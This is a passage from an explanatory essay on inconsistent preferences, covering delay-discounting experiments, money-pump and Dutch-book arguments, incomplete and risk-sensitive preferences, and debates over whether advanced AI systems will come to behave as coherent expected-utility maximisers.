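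Read and van Leeuwen offered employees at workplaces in Amsterdam a free snack, to be delivered at a set time a week later, and asked them to choose in advance between fruit and junk food such as chocolate bars or crisps. When they came back, they pretended not to know the earlier choices and let everyone choose again. Of the 200 participants, 99 had chosen fruit in advance, but only about 34 chose it on the spot. Roughly 70 of the 99 switched to junk food, while about five of the other 101 switched to fruit.

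People's preferences change partly because they predict their appetites badly. Read and van Leeuwen asked participants to choose a snack in advance, some just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. Among those due to get their snack after lunch, 74% chose fruit if they were asked just after lunch, but only 56% did if they were asked late in the afternoon. Still, this can't be the whole explanation. People who chose just after lunch both times could judge their future appetite by their present one, yet 62% of those who had planned to eat fruit switched.

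Some reversals go towards the later reward. Four studies in *An Investigation of Time Inconsistency* found that people may prefer a smaller, sooner reward in advance, then decide to wait for the larger one once the smaller one becomes available. Neither the hyperbolic formula nor present bias predicts this, so something else must also affect people's choices.

### When the reward might not arrive

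A falling discount rate can be reasonable if the reward is uncertain. Suppose a friend has promised a woman money, but the promise might fall through. The chance of this happening on any given day is the hazard rate. If she knows the rate is h, the chance that the promise still stands after t days is e^(−ht). If she cares only about the average amount she will receive, she discounts exponentially.

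But she may not know h. Suppose she thinks low rates are likelier than high ones, and her beliefs follow an exponential distribution with an average of k. Then the chance that the promise survives for t days, averaged over the possible rates, is

∫ e^(−ht) × (1/k)e^(−h/k) dh = 1 / (1 + kt).

Peter Sozou pointed out in 1998 that this is the hyperbolic formula. The rate falls because a promise that has held for two months probably came from a reliable friend, so it is unlikely to fail in the third.

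This makes some of the preferences in the table reasonable, but it doesn't justify the switch. On a single day, with k = 0.1, she can sensibly prefer $50 now to $100 in thirty days and also prefer $100 in ninety days to $50 in sixty. Suppose she plans to wait for the $100, sixty days pass, and her friend's promise still stands. She has learned that he is more reliable than she feared, so her estimate of the average hazard should fall from 0.1 to 0.1 / (1 + 0.1 × 60), or about 0.014. With this value of k, $100 in thirty days is worth 100 / (1 + 0.014 × 30), or about $70, which is more than $50, so she keeps to her plan.

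Uncertainty about the hazard therefore removes the inconsistency only for someone who updates her beliefs as the reward survives. If she goes back to k = 0.1 every morning, she will take the $50, and the risk of waiting doesn't justify this because she is ignoring what she has learned over the last sixty days. The argument also applies only when one reward comes later than the other. In the Amsterdam study, both snacks would arrive at the same time, so doubts about delivery gave nobody a reason to switch between them.

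### Does a change of plan prove inconsistency?

People who change their plans may also have learned something about what they want. Strack and Taubinsky argue in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* (working paper 2021, journal publication 2026) that most experiments like the Amsterdam one can't rule this out, even when nearly all the changes go in one direction.

In their example, a person prefers the unhealthy snack by one unit of utility on 80% of days. On the other 20% she feels stuffed and prefers the healthy one by five. If she doesn't know in advance which kind of day it will be, the healthy snack is the better plan, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. When the day comes, she will switch to the unhealthy snack four times out of five, but her preferences are consistent throughout.

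Uncertainty about future feelings can reproduce the main result of the snack study. Suppose 38% of people don't know in advance how they will feel and the other 62% do. All of the first group and a fifth of the second will plan to eat fruit, about 50% of people in total. On the day, only 20% will choose fruit, and nobody will switch from junk food to fruit.

Strack and Taubinsky then conclude that, with two options, the only revision a consistent person could not make is switching every time. If someone plans to eat fruit but would choose chocolate on every possible day, she had no reason to plan for fruit. If she would still choose fruit on even one day in fifty, she might care about it enough on that day to justify the plan.

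A similar condition applies to choices along a scale, such as how to split a task between today and tomorrow, if a person likes points less the further they are from her favourite. Someone who plans an even split is provably inconsistent only if she revises it in the same direction every time. For options with no natural order, such as several different meals, the general test compares lotteries over them. Preferences fail the test if one lottery is better than another by the advance ranking but worse by the later ranking in every circumstance. Strack and Taubinsky knew of no experiment on revised plans in which people always reversed their ranking of a pair of options.

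These results show that the consistent explanation is possible, but they don't make it likely. It is hard to believe that so many office workers chose a banana to guard against the rare afternoon when a chocolate bar would disgust them. But the problem also affects attempts to measure present bias. Strack and Taubinsky consider workers who plan to do half of a task in the first of two periods but do only 45% on average when the time comes, figures close to those in a well-known experiment. The same data give values of β from 0.15 (an extreme bias towards the present) to 8.17 (an even more extreme bias towards the future), depending on what one assumes the workers learn and when.

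There is also some evidence that passing circumstances matter. A study of food choices tested the same people twice, and their tendency to switch to unhealthier food on one occasion correlated only weakly (0.2 to 0.33) with their tendency on the other. Switching on one occasion therefore predicts only 4% to 11% of the variation in switching on the other. Everyone could still share a bias, because the correlation only reflects differences between people.

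A better test of consistency is to ask how much people would pay. Suppose that, deciding in advance, someone would give up $1 of money due much later to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, there is an 80% chance that she would pay $1 to get the unhealthy snack instead, and a 20% chance that she would pay $5 to get the healthy one. On average, the healthy snack is then worth 0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1 = $0.20 more to her, less than the $1 she would pay in advance. If her preferences were consistent, the two amounts would be equal. The test assumes that her appetite doesn't affect how much she values the later money, which is plausible for small sums.

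### Naive and sophisticated planners

Two people with the same inconsistent preferences can behave differently if only one of them expects her preferences to change. Economists call a person naive if she believes she will follow her current plan and sophisticated if she correctly predicts that she won't.

Suppose a tax return takes 6 hours if you do it on Monday, 8 on Tuesday, 11 on Wednesday and 17 on Thursday, when it is due, because the papers get harder to find. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, an hour of work today feels twice as bad as an hour on any later day. On Sunday, all the work is in the future, so the best plan is to do the return on Monday.

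On Monday, a naive person can do a task in 6 hours now or 8 hours tomorrow. Tomorrow's 8 hours feel like 4, so she puts the task off until Tuesday. On Tuesday, she compares 8 hours now with 11 tomorrow, which feel like 5.5, and puts it off again. On Wednesday, she compares 11 hours now with 17 tomorrow, which feel like 8.5, so she delays once more and works 17 hours on Thursday.

A sophisticated person knows that if she reaches Wednesday she will wait until Thursday. On Tuesday she is therefore choosing between 8 hours of work now and 17 on Thursday, which feel like 8.5, so she does the work. On Monday she foresees this and waits until Tuesday. Strotz called this strategy consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those she will actually follow. She would do better if she could bind herself on Sunday to file on Monday, which he called precommitment.

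The same preferences can therefore lead someone to file on Monday, Tuesday or Thursday, which makes it harder for a person or a machine to infer from the date what she wanted. Strack and Taubinsky note that studies typically find people partly aware of their inconsistency, but partial awareness may not help. If the taxpayer thinks her β will be 0.7 in future, on Monday she expects to do the work on Wednesday. When Wednesday comes, she puts it off and finishes on Thursday, as the naive person does.

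Strotz saw commitments in many ordinary arrangements. People joined Christmas savings clubs that paid little interest, and he took his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by being paid sooner. Some pigeons commit themselves too. Ainslie (1974), in *Impulse control in pigeons*, gave birds a small amount of food at once if they pecked a key and a larger amount later if they didn't. Most took the small reward on more than 95% of trials. He then added a key of a different colour that the birds could peck earlier to block the small reward. Three of the ten consistently pecked it, forcing themselves to wait for the larger one. They left it alone when pecking it didn't block the small reward, which suggests that they weren't pecking it merely out of habit.

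Commitment seems to be better evidence of inconsistency than a changed plan, because someone who expects to stand by her preferences gains nothing by giving up options. But it is still an unreliable measure. Strack and Taubinsky point out that some people commit by mistake, while others who are inconsistent decline because they don't know what they will need later. Strotz had already given this uncertainty as the reason people don't commit more often. In *Choice reversal without temptation*, Casari and Dragone (2015) recorded people's plans and then followed them over several dates. They found that many people reversed their choices and that many also wanted to keep their options open.

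## Is it irrational to have inconsistent preferences?

Someone who contradicts herself in the ways described so far may still get what she wants most of the time, so she isn't obviously irrational. The best-known argument that she is irrational relies on the money pump, the series of losing trades introduced in the first section.

### The dean and the three contracts

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) retells an example from 1955. A university has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The dean could also give her an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. If two posts are one rank apart, she prefers the more prestigious one, because the difference in pay is small. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship, because $1,000 is too much to give up. Her preferences form a cycle, like the one Tversky tried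 to produce with his five bets.

The dean charges her $20 for each change of contract:

| Contract she holds | Contract the dean offers | Why she accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full professor, $5,000 | Assistant professor, $6,000 | much better pay | $20 |
| Assistant professor, $6,000 | Associate professor, $5,500 | higher rank for slightly less pay | $40 |
| Associate professor, $5,500 | Full professor, $5,000 | higher rank for slightly less pay | $60 |

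She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can begin again.

The pump works only if the candidate will pay for what she prefers. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers one option to another prefers it by some margin, so a small enough fee won't change her mind. Her preferences must also stay the same throughout. If she notices what is happening and drops a preference, she keeps her money, but she has accepted the argument's conclusion that the cycle was a mistake.

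She must also ignore the past and the future. In *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum user objects that the agent in the standard story behaves as if each choice were its last. A candidate who remembered her first two payments, or saw the third coming, could stop paying. Gustafsson agrees that the standard story isn't convincing. If the dean knows what he will offer next and the candidate doesn't, her loss may show only that she lacked information. A good money pump has to work on someone who knows every offer in advance.

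### Can foresight stop the pump?

Suppose the dean announces all three trades beforehand, and the meeting ends as soon as the candidate refuses one. She can use backward induction, reasoning back from the last offer as the sophisticated taxpayer in the last section did from her deadline. If she accepted the associate professorship, she would then pay to get the full professorship back, which would leave her with her original post and $60 less. She prefers to stop at the assistant professorship. The pump fails because she pays only $20, for a post she likes better than the one she started with.

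Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, defeat this strategy by changing the offers. The candidate again starts with the full professorship. The dean makes up to three offers, and the meeting ends as soon as she accepts one:

1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. Swap the full professorship for the associate professorship, free of charge.
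3. Swap the full professorship for the assistant professorship, free of charge.

If she reached the last offer, she would take the assistant professorship. So if the dean offered her the associate professorship earlier, she would choose it over the assistant professorship. At the start, she is therefore choosing between the full professorship with a $20 fee and the associate professorship, and she pays the $20. She could have kept her post without paying by refusing all three offers, but she knows she would accept one of the later ones.

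Philosophers already had a money pump that worked on people with foresight, but its weakness was that it assumed the candidate would still trust herself to choose rationally after making an irrational choice. In the newer version, she pays at once and the meeting ends, so the argument needs only the weaker assumption that she is rational, and trusts herself to be, as long as she has made no mistake.

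To see why this is enough, suppose she could reach the last offer without making a mistake. She would then take the assistant professorship, and she would have known this when the dean offered her the associate professorship. She prefers the associate professorship to the assistant professorship, so refusing it was a mistake, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose she could reach the offer of the associate professorship without a mistake. She would accept it, and she would have known this when the dean asked for $20. She prefers paying the $20 to becoming an associate professor, so refusing to pay was also a mistake, which leaves paying as her only choice.

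The fee can be large. If a few cents more or less never change her ranking of the posts, the dean can add earlier rounds with slightly higher fees. Gustafsson extends the series until she pays more than $1,000,000.

Few people ever meet such a dean, and someone with cyclic preferences might never lose money. Gustafsson accepts this, because his argument doesn't depend on actual losses. He assumes that if a set of preferences would force someone to act irrationally in even one possible situation, the preferences are irrational in every situation, since whether a person is rational shouldn't depend on whom she meets. Someone who thinks that preferences are only tools for dealing with the situations people actually face can reject this assumption.

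Critics also object that the argument would count some rational preferences as irrational. In one example, a trader keeps offering a woman one more dollar, without end, but takes back everything and charges her a fee if she never stops accepting. Preferring more money to less is hardly irrational, yet it seems to require her to accept every offer, which would leave her worse off. Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require her to accept them all, because if it did, she would foresee the loss and refuse the first dollar. Wherever she stops, though, she misses money she could have had. He therefore has to claim that paying for something one could have kept for free is a sign of irrationality but missing a gain is not.

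### Betting on inconsistent beliefs

Inconsistent beliefs can also lead to a sure loss. The person in the first section put the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% and the chance of a dry day at 40%. If she prices bets by her beliefs, she will pay $70 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains and $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost her $110 and exactly one of them pays, so she loses $10 whatever the weather. If her percentages added up to less than 100, a bookmaker could make the same kind of profit by buying the tickets from her. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

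The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes two versions of the argument in *There are no coherence theorems*. In the first, a bookmaker can lead a person into a sure loss if and only if her degrees of belief violate the laws of probability. In the second, which covers changes of belief, she avoids a sure loss only if, on learning a fact, she adopts the probabilities she previously assigned on the supposition that it was true.

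She could refuse to bet, but she would still value the two tickets at $110 when together they guarantee only $100. Like someone who chooses one bet but puts a higher price on another, she values the same thing differently depending on how it is presented. As Thornley points out, however, Dutch book arguments constrain only beliefs. A person with consistent probabilities can still have cyclic preferences.

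### What if she can't compare the options?

Transitivity requires more than avoiding cycles. *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (Mongin, 2012) notes that the classic pump doesn't cover the other ways transitivity can fail. For example, the coffee drinker in the first section might be indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but prefer one lump to three. She has no reason to pay for the first two swaps, so a trader gives her a cent to move from one lump to two and another cent to move from two to three. He then charges her five cents to go back to one, which leaves her three cents poorer.

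This works only if a cent is enough to break a tie. A cent is enough if she is indifferent between the options, but it may not be if she can't compare them. The argument for full transitivity therefore depends on completeness, the assumption that she can compare any two options.

Thornley gives the example of someone who can't compare a Fabergé egg with her long-lost wedding album. She doesn't prefer either, but she isn't indifferent between them. Philosophers call this kind of incompleteness a preferential gap. If she were indifferent, as she might be between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills, adding a dollar to one option would make her choose it, but adding a dollar to the egg wouldn't make her choose the egg.

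She prefers the egg to the egg with a $1 fee, but she can't rank the album against either. She starts with the egg, and a dealer offers to swap it for the album. She doesn't prefer the egg, so she may accept. He then offers her the egg back for the album and $1. She doesn't prefer keeping the album, so she may accept again. If she makes both trades, she ends up with the egg she started with and a dollar less.

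Unlike the candidate in the dean's office, she didn't have to accept either trade. Gustafsson concedes that this makes it a poor money pump, since the dealer might only swap an album for an egg. He therefore looks for a series of offers that forces her to pay, which requires a rule of precaution. He reasons that once she has given up the free egg, taking the egg with a fee can't be irrational, because she doesn't prefer the album to it. But the two trades together are irrational, so the mistake must have been giving up the free egg. He concludes that no one should give up A for a choice between A-minus and B, even if they would then choose B.

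The dealer can then make her up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

If she reached the last offer, she might accept or refuse it. Under the rule, she should therefore take the album while it is free, so that she can't end up paying for it. When the dealer asks for $2, she is choosing between the egg with a $2 fee and the album. She can't compare these, so she might pay. Under the rule, she should therefore pay $1 at the start to avoid the risk of paying $2. Yet she could have kept the egg for nothing by refusing all four offers.

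Following the rule means protecting herself from a choice that is entirely up to her. Thornley proposes that she instead adopt a policy of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. In the original pair of trades, she can swap the egg for the album but will then refuse to pay a fee to get the egg back. When she faces the four offers, she won't pay $2 after refusing to pay $1, and she won't pay for the album after refusing it for free. She can therefore safely refuse everything and keep the egg.

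Thornley also proves that the policy never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the offers in advance, and she can use backward induction. Suppose she has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy rules out B because she likes it less than A. This would conflict with her preferences only if she liked C less than B. But by transitivity she would then like C less than A too, so she would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than A and taken A instead.

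Gustafsson considers a similar policy in his book and denies that rationality can require it. When the owner of the album is offered the egg for a fee, she can no longer get it for free, and Gustafsson sees no reason why an option she can't have should affect her choice. Thornley is asking how advanced artificial agents will behave, so he only needs to claim that some of them might follow the policy. A person may also follow it even if rationality doesn't require it. She then has incomplete preferences but never pays for what she could have kept, so it is hard to blame a loss on incomplete preferences alone.

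Charlie Steiner, a reader of Thornley's post, argued that an agent with preference gaps and a good memory will appear to an observer to value equally whichever options it considered first, and that after enough choices it will seem to have complete preferences. But an observer can sometimes tell a gap from indifference. If a woman chooses the egg over the album, later swaps the egg for the album for free, and then refuses the egg plus a dollar, she isn't indifferent, unless her tastes have changed. Another reader objected that remembering every rejected option uses memory the agent might put to better use.

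Others objected to the title, since results such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem plainly concern a kind of coherence. Thornley answered that, whatever these theorems are called, none of them shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid choosing something worse than it could have had. The complete class theorem does concern such choices, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

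Gaps needn't prevent sensible choice, either. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) examine arguments that use an extra dollar to reveal a gap. They conclude that such arguments need not reveal a problem for rational choice, and arguably do so only if the underlying ranking is complete. If the woman's ranking were complete, she would have to be indifferent between the egg and the album, and her failure to prefer the egg plus a dollar would violate transitivity. If she can't compare them, she violates completeness but no other requirement.

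### Is it irrational to care about risk?

Allais defended his choices by rejecting independence. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends the same position in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She argues that a person may care about how a gamble's good and bad outcomes are distributed as well as about its expected utility, and that how much weight they give the worst case is as much up to them as what they want.

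In Buchak's theory, the value of a gamble starts with the utility of its worst outcome. Each step up to a better outcome then adds the gain in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², gains that aren't certain count for less, so the person is cautious. Suppose she assigns utility 0 to nothing, 1 to $1 million and 2 to $5 million. The Allais options then have these values:

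| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 1 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901 |
| Second choice | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 | 0.10² × 2 = 0.0200 |

She chooses A the first time and B the second, as most people do, and she can explain both choices with a single attitude to risk.

But she is vulnerable to a money pump that Gustafsson describes for violations of independence. Suppose she is about to receive $1 million for certain. A trader tells her that there is an 11% chance he will offer to swap it for a gamble with a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million and a 1 in 11 chance of nothing. If he makes the offer, she will accept, because the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, to her. Waiting gives her an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. This is option B in the first Allais choice, and she prefers a certain $1 million to it, even after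 paying a small fee. So she pays the trader never to make the offer, although she could have kept the whole million by waiting and refusing the swap. A more cautious person, who would refuse the swap, can face a similar scheme based on the second Allais choice.

Edward McClennen's answer to such schemes was resolute choice, which means making a plan and carrying it out even if one would choose differently without it. A resolute person decides at the start to refuse the swap, refuses it if it is offered, and keeps both the million and the fee. The candidate in the dean's office could escape the same way by resolving to refuse all three offers.

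Gustafsson considers how a resolute person could turn down the trader's offer. If she still prefers the gamble, all things considered, she has to act against her own preference. If her plan has changed her preferences, she avoids the loss only by giving up the preferences the argument was directed against. If the plan makes her unable to accept, as the ropes kept Odysseus at the mast, then she had the extra option of binding herself at the start, and the argument is about people who don't have that option.

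Gustafsson assumes in his replies that only what a person can still get should affect her choice. Someone who thinks that a good reason for making a plan is also a reason for keeping it will disagree, and the fact that people admire those who keep their resolutions gives this view some support. Buchak's cautious agent can therefore be defended, but only if she gives her past plans more weight than Gustafsson thinks they deserve.

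### How finely can she describe the outcomes?

Another defence of the Allais choices is that they don't violate independence. Someone who gambles in the first choice and wins nothing will know that she turned down a certain million. In the second choice, she would probably have won nothing whichever gamble she took. Winning nothing and regretting it is a worse outcome than just winning nothing, so the shared parts of the gambles no longer cancel out.

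Suppose she assigns utility 0 to getting nothing, 1 to $1 million, 1.2 to $5 million and −2 to getting nothing and regretting it. In the first choice, B has an expected utility of 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 1.2 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.99, which is less than the 1 she gets from the certain million. In the second, B has an expected utility of 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.12, and A has 0.11. She therefore maximises expected utility by choosing A in the first case and B in the second, which are the Allais choices.

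Fairness can matter in the same way. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. This appears to violate independence, because a coin toss between two equally good outcomes should be as good as either. The violation disappears if "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a better outcome than "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her".

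But this defence can excuse any preferences. The guest in the first section, whose preferences among tea, coffee and juice formed a cycle, could claim that "tea when I could have had coffee" and "tea when I could have had juice" are different outcomes, which would remove the cycle. The candidate could likewise claim that she prefers not to be money-pumped. The philosopher John Broome concluded that if people may describe outcomes as finely as they like, no pattern of choice violates the axioms.

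Yet some fine distinctions are reasonable. In Broome's example, a man prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. Staying at home does seem to be a different outcome for him depending on whether the alternative is Rome or the mountains.

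Broome's solution was to count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson uses a close variant: two outcomes are the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. A man can reasonably care about being a coward, but it is hard to see why the guest should care that there was also juice. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about being money-pumped, because by the time the candidate could act on this preference, she can no longer expect to keep her post for free.

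Regret passes the test if it is a painful feeling that the person will actually have. But some people might make the Allais choices even if they could take a pill that made them forget what they had turned down. Regret can't make their choices consistent, so they would have to reject independence, as Buchak does.

The economist Amartya Sen described several choices that look inconsistent until one knows the reason for them. In one example, a polite guest never takes the largest slice of cake. If there is a small slice and a medium one, she takes the small one. If her host adds a large slice, she takes the medium one. She follows the same rule both times, but her choices violate a standard condition of consistency, that someone who picks an option should still pick it when other options are removed.

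In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would have gone home if he had offered her a choice of tea or cocaine. She would have valued tea just as much, but she would have learned something about him from the offer of cocaine. Sen concluded that an observer can't judge whether choices are consistent without knowing something about what the person values, is trying to do or has learned.

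### Is consistency enough?

Many economists and philosophers would prefer rationality to be only a matter of consistency, which would mean that it doesn't limit what people may care about. Their view goes back to David Hume, who wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. On the modern Humean view, rationality concerns how a person's preferences fit together and how they fit with her beliefs, but it does not restrict what she may ultimately want.

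In 1993 Broome argued that this position is unstable. A requirement of consistency rules out no preferences unless there is some limit on how people describe outcomes, and his limit depends on which preferences are rational. A Humean who wants to criticise cyclic preferences must therefore accept some judgement about which differences between outcomes are worth distinguishing. A more radical Humean can reject all such judgements, but then she can't call the guest with the three drinks irrational.

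Derek Parfit attacked the Humean view more directly in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any on a future Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than mild pain on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs. He knows that the agony will be just as bad on a Tuesday, and that he will mind it when it comes. Yet on any given day his preferences can satisfy all four axioms, because he can have a utility function that gives no weight to future Tuesdays.

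A Humean can reply that this man is inconsistent over time, since on Monday he would pay to move a painful operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and on Tuesday morning he would pay to move it back. But the example can be changed to remove this inconsistency. A hospital manager who schedules other people's operations might give no weight to pain they feel on a Tuesday, even on the day itself. Her preferences could be complete, transitive and the same every day of the week, and no trader could exploit them. They would still seem unreasonable, because the day of the week makes no difference to how much an operation hurts.

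The Humean can call the manager cruel but deny that she is irrational. The philosopher Sharon Street defended Parfit's man in a similar way in 2009. She argued that if we imagine in detail someone whose attitudes really do fit together in this way, he seems strange and unlike us, but he needn't be making a mistake. The disagreement is hard to settle because neither side thinks the man has got any fact wrong or miscalculated how to get what he wants.

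### Which requirements have the best case?

The case against cyclic preferences is the strongest. The candidate pays for her own job even though she knows every offer in advance, and the argument assumes none of the other axioms. Her preferences are also a problem even if nobody tries to exploit them, because if the dean offered her a choice of all three contracts, she would prefer another contract to whichever she picked. The case for consistent probabilities is nearly as strong, because someone whose probabilities are inconsistent values the same $100 at two different prices.

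The case for the rest of transitivity is a little weaker, because it applies only to people who can compare all the options. Independence is more doubtful as a requirement of rationality. Someone who violates it can lose money even with foresight, but Buchak's cautious agent, unlike the candidate, can always say which gamble she likes best and why. If she also keeps to her plans, the remaining objection is that she is wrong to let those plans guide her.

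The case for completeness is weaker still, since a person can have gaps in her preferences, follow Thornley's policy and never pay for what she could have kept. This also weakens the case for other axioms because, as Thornley notes, Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. But Gustafsson's arguments for a ban on cycles and for a weaker form of independence don't need that assumption. Buchak's agent violates even this weaker form, which forbids a strict preference from reversing when the same third outcome is mixed into both options.

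Money pumps support continuity least, and Gustafsson claims only that his argument for it is almost a money pump. His example is a person who prefers two candy bars to one and would hate to die, but won't accept any risk of death, however small, for the second bar. She would pay a dollar to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk of death, and the same dollar if the risk were a trillion times smaller. She gets a little more safety each time, though the price looks excessive. A person can violate continuity in this way, satisfy the other three axioms, and never face a series of trades that makes her certain to lose.

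## Is there reason to expect advanced AI to become consistent?

Philosophers devised money pumps to show what is wrong with inconsistent preferences, but some AI researchers have used them to predict what machines will be like. They reason that if inconsistency makes an agent waste things it values, an agent that is good enough at getting what it values will stop being inconsistent.

### Machina economicus

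Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, describe AI research as an attempt to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. They call this synthetic agent *machina economicus*. Real people fit the theory badly, as the experiments on bets and delayed rewards show, but Parkes and Wellman think machines may fit it better. If so, economists' theories about designing markets for rational participants may be more useful for machines than for people.

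However, Parkes didn't expect machines to be fully rational. In *The unintended consequences of rationality*, a Harvard SEAS interview about the paper, he said that computers can't solve some problems optimally. He cited one success, a program that had effectively solved a two-player version of poker after decades of research, but thought perfect rationality would almost surely remain out of reach in many complex real-world settings.

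Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, represent their goals as utility functions and try to approximate rational economic behaviour, unless something explicitly counteracted these tendencies. On his view, something like *machina economicus* would emerge even if engineers were not trying to build it.

In the transcript of his talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She would drive in circles, using up time and energy without improving her situation by her own standards. Rivals could also take advantage of her. Omohundro thought that markets and natural selection tend to remove such flaws, but only the ones that competitors are currently exploiting. A machine that can examine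 and rewrite itself has a reason to look for every flaw, including those nobody has exploited yet, and to remove them if this doesn't take too many resources. He concluded that in the limit it would behave as a rational economic agent.

### From avoidable losses to expected utility

Omohundro's reasoning is an early coherence argument, which means an argument that an agent will suffer avoidable losses unless it acts as an expected-utility maximiser. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), states the version about machines roughly as follows:

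1. If an agent's preferences violate any of the four axioms, someone could offer it a series of trades that would make it certain to lose.
2. Advanced AI systems will not be open to such losses.
3. So the preferences of advanced AI systems will satisfy the axioms.
4. Any agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms acts as if it maximises expected utility.
5. So advanced AI systems will act as if they maximise expected utility.

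Step 4 is a theorem, but Bales rejects the assumptions in steps 1 and 2. He also denies that the conclusion, even if true, would help anyone predict what an AI system will do.

Step 1 fails because the argument for continuity falls short of a true money pump, as the last section explained. Bales imagines an AI system that promotes wellbeing and treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. The system violates continuity because it would pay a fixed price to remove any risk of this outcome, however small. But it isn't obviously easy to cheat. If a stranger offers to prevent infinite suffering for £100, the system still has to consider whether he is lying and whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere.

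An agent can therefore avoid every money pump without maximising expected utility. If Thornley's policy from the last section works for machines, an agent with incomplete preferences can do this too. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is to model how advanced AI behaves, but he doesn't rely on this.

Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on a reference website that covers AI safety, defends the weaker conclusion that people won't be able to predict any large and specific inconsistency in a highly optimised agent. The reasoning is that an inconsistency worth noticing leaves the agent worse off, and one that people can predict takes only a human amount of thinking to find. A process powerful enough to produce a very advanced agent should also be able to find and remove it.

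Pressure to avoid waste can make an agent more consistent even if nobody involved is aiming at rationality or knows what transitivity is. Suppose an agent takes three $50 taxi rides and ends up back where it started. If its programmers or the agent itself see the $150 as wasted, or its training penalises the loss, the behaviour will tend to disappear.

Arbital says only that the agent will *appear* coherent, because perfect coherence takes too much computation. Suppose someone asks an agent how likely a mathematical statement A is to be true, and then how likely A and B are to both be true. To be coherent, the agent can't give a higher probability the second time. But if B is a useful step in proving A, the second question may help the agent see why A is true, so its second answer may be higher. An onlooker could point out the contradiction afterwards, but would have found it hard to predict.

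### Where would the pressure come from?

An AI will become more consistent only if something responds to the losses that inconsistency causes. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three ways this could happen: an agent may reform itself, the process that produces it may favour more consistent agents, and consistent agents may outcompete inconsistent ones. The process that produces an agent includes designers who correct waste when they see it and training that rewards results.

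Self-correction is the most demanding route. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists four conditions for it. The agent must detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if it involves many preferences at once. The likely loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority. The agent must be able to change its own preferences, and it must see the loss as a reason to do so. An agent that has paid for a series of swaps, each of which it liked, could instead conclude that losing the money was good.

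Designers have a slightly different incentive, because they want a machine that does what they want. In one of Grace's examples, a machine always values red balls more on Tuesdays. Its preferences are consistent, but if it pays $15 for a red ball on a Tuesday and its owner would never pay even $13, the owner will want to change it. Designers therefore push a machine towards consistency only to the extent that their own preferences are consistent. For example, an owner who would make the Allais choices might be annoyed by a machine that didn't make them for her.

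Competition has not removed inconsistency from companies. Many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce Condorcet cycles even if every director has a consistent ranking. Bales, who gives this example, suggests that either the cycles do little damage in practice or the benefits of majority voting outweigh it. He also cites evidence that many animals satisfy the axioms at least approximately, while people violate them in various ways. Perhaps a creature with a more detailed picture of the world has more preferences to keep in order. He regards both points as suggestive, not decisive.

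Arbital also allows for exceptions. Developers might run a fixed set of algorithms on a huge amount of computing power and prevent the system from modifying itself or building other agents. Such a system could be very capable and still have inconsistencies that people can predict. Inconsistencies that do the agent no harm could also survive, because removing them would take effort and gain nothing. The article therefore advises developers not to make a system's safety depend on its becoming consistent.

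### Does maximising expected utility predict anything?

Even if advanced AI systems come to maximise expected utility, we may not be able to predict anything about their behaviour from that fact. Grace attributes this objection to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, and illustrates it with a creature that lies on the ground and twitches. We can describe the creature as a perfect maximiser by assigning a utility of 1 to whatever twitch it makes in each situation and 0 to everything else. Any other behaviour maximises some utility function for the same reason.

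The objection matters because people who worry about advanced AI usually want to show that it will be goal-directed, meaning roughly that it will steer towards certain outcomes in many different situations and gather resources to bring them about. The twitching creature does neither, yet its behaviour violates none of the axioms, so consistency alone doesn't imply goal-directedness.

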